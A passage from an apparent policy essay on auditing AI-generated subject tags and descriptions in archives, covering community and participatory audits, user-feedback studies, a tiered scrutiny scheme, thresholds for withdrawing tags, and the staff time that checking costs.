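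A regulator could compel an archive to open its logs, but the law's risk categories put most AI tagging outside the regulator's authority. If lawmakers extended its powers, the regulator could require publicly funded archives to keep the records a check needs and publish audit results, without ruling on individual descriptions.

The communities described in archival material know things that no other auditor does. *Enriching the Invisible* describes how staff at the University of Cape Town used Microsoft's Copilot to extract keywords from interviews with people whom the apartheid government had placed under banning orders. A checker with the transcript can see whether a keyword appears in it, but the people who lived under the orders, or their families, can say whether the keywords cover what mattered. At the Groningen Archives in the Netherlands, which hold recordings from local and regional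 broadcasters, a group of volunteers already monitors the accuracy of AI metadata.

*Tackling Embedded Bias in Resource Descriptions through User Feedback and User-Driven Metadata* (Lake and Nicholson, 2025) reports a North Carolina study that asked users about wording, through a university campus survey with 354 responses and 12 interviews. Respondents ranked "LGBTQ+ people" far above the Library of Congress's "Sexual minorities", which interviewees found odd and old-fashioned more than offensive. Hispanic respondents preferred "Latino/a" and "Hispanic" to the newer "Latinx" and "Latine", so librarians who adopted the newest term would have chosen one that these respondents liked less.

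Only about 2 per cent of the people who received the survey answered it, and the interviewees were frequent users of the catalogue. Several did not understand how subject searching differs from keyword searching. Such feedback is good evidence about the words people see, but an archive can learn little from it about items they never found. An archive should therefore let people report a mistaken tag through a link beside it, and describe what they expected to find in a box on the results page. It should record both kinds of report with its decisions so that an auditor can see how it handled them.

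Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM), a project based at the University of Glasgow, is trying to give heritage staff their own method for auditing AI. *Generative AI for Cultural Heritage* (Bartliff, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's December 2024 workshop, where participants sorted their concerns about AI-enriched metadata, rated the risks, wrote audit scenarios and sketched the screens of an audit tool. *Participatory harm auditing of generative-AI for use in cultural heritage* (O'Hara, Soufan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later workshop held to find measures that heritage staff could use.

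This approach helps staff name harms that an engineer would not think to measure. In PHAWM's *Example Questions for Workshop Participants*, participants act as an audit team and decide whether an organisation should use a tool. An archive would need to repeat the exercise after adoption, because a tool that passed in 2025 may run on a different model in 2026. The workshops were about designing audits, and it would take an experiment to find out whether teams that use these designs catch more errors.

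A large collection needs more than one auditor. It would make sense for the archive to keep the records and draw the samples, a shared body to supply the test material and methods, and people from the groups the metadata describes to choose some of the searches and judge the wording. Outside researchers could then repeat part of the work every few years.

### How much scrutiny, and when to withdraw tags

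An archive doesn't need to examine every use of AI equally closely. Scrutiny should rise with the number of items, with the sensitivity of the people described, and with automatic publication. A scheme might look like this:

| Use of AI | People described | Staff approval before publication | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of 500 gardening programmes | Rarely the subject | Yes | Keep the records and check 100 items blind |
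| Subject tags for 100,000 news segments | Many, some of them in disputes | Yes | Check 300 items blind, measure recall for one contested topic, and compare searches with and without the tags |
| The same subject tags | Many, some of them in disputes | No | Make the same checks before release, then draw a new sample every quarter |
| Names from face recognition across several archives | Identifiable, living people | No | Add an outside auditor and a quick way for people to have names removed |

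In a blind check, the checker writes her own tags before seeing the machine's. Even if a check of 100 sampled items finds no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 3 per cent. Sensitive material can need closer checking even when the collection is small. For fifty interviews with former psychiatric patients, staff should read every tag before publication and ask the interviewees or their representatives about the wording.

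The archive should set its limits before it sees the results, because any figure can seem acceptable afterwards. If even one tag misnames a living person, staff should hide it the same day, then check other tags from the same source. If a type of tag falls below the required precision, say 170 correct out of 200 (85 per cent) where the archive requires 95 per cent, the software should stop publishing tags of that type without review until a new sample passes.

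Unequal recall is more often a reason to repair a tag than to withdraw it. In the factory example, removing the tag would make the two sides equal again, but it would also hide 1,600 correctly tagged reports. Staff should instead look for the 300 union reports that the software missed. Withdrawing tags makes sense when the comparison of searches shows that less relevant items have replaced relevant ones, or when a sample fails and nobody can establish where the tags came from.

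To withdraw tags, staff should remove them from the search index but keep them in the log. Deleting them would destroy the evidence and make it harder to correct copies in other databases. To stop a whole system, an archive could adapt NARA's "hard stop" policy, under which the agency will halt any AI system that doesn't comply with its mandatory risk practices until staff have fixed the problem and validated the system again. The policy covers breaches of procedure, so the archive would have to add poor results as a reason to stop.

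### What the checking costs

The strongest objection to checking and record-keeping is that they take time from staff who have too little of it. At American University, an AI tool roughly tripled the rate at which staff produced metadata while two key posts were vacant. The Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision found that lack of funding was the main obstacle for audiovisual archives that had not begun to use AI. Delaying publication is sure to do some harm, whereas the harm from uneven tagging may turn out to be small.

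This is a good argument against requiring every archive to finish an audit before it publishes anything. Gardening programmes can go online immediately with a label, and staff can draw the sample later. Only the uses in the lower half of the table need to wait, and even for those an archive could release the subject tags while it tests the names.

Checking also takes less time than one might expect. If a blind check takes ten minutes an item and each simpler judgement takes two, checking 300 news segments would take 50 hours, measuring recall for one topic with 2,000 judgements would take 67, and judging 500 search results would take 17. The total of 134 hours is about 4 per cent of a year's work for two full-time cataloguers. In the same time, an abstractor at Vanderbilt could describe 17 to 22 hours of news by hand.

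The number of checks an audit needs barely depends on the size of the collection, just as an opinion poll of a large country needs no more respondents than a poll of a small one. An archive with a million segments could run the same audit in 134 hours, provided the topic was about as common. Shared among 120 archives like meemoo's partners, the work would take each archive little more than an hour.

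Some of the time could come from reducing routine review of AI-generated tags. Approving 50,000 tags at ten seconds each takes 139 hours. If staff accept most of the tags they see, as the participants in Schroeder's experiment did, those hours would be better spent on a blind sample. Staff should still review names and sensitive collections, where one mistake can do serious harm.

An archive run entirely by volunteers may not have even 17 hours to audit 100 items. It can still save the prompt, the model's name, the date and the old descriptions in a folder each time it runs the software. This takes a few minutes and lets someone else do the audit later.
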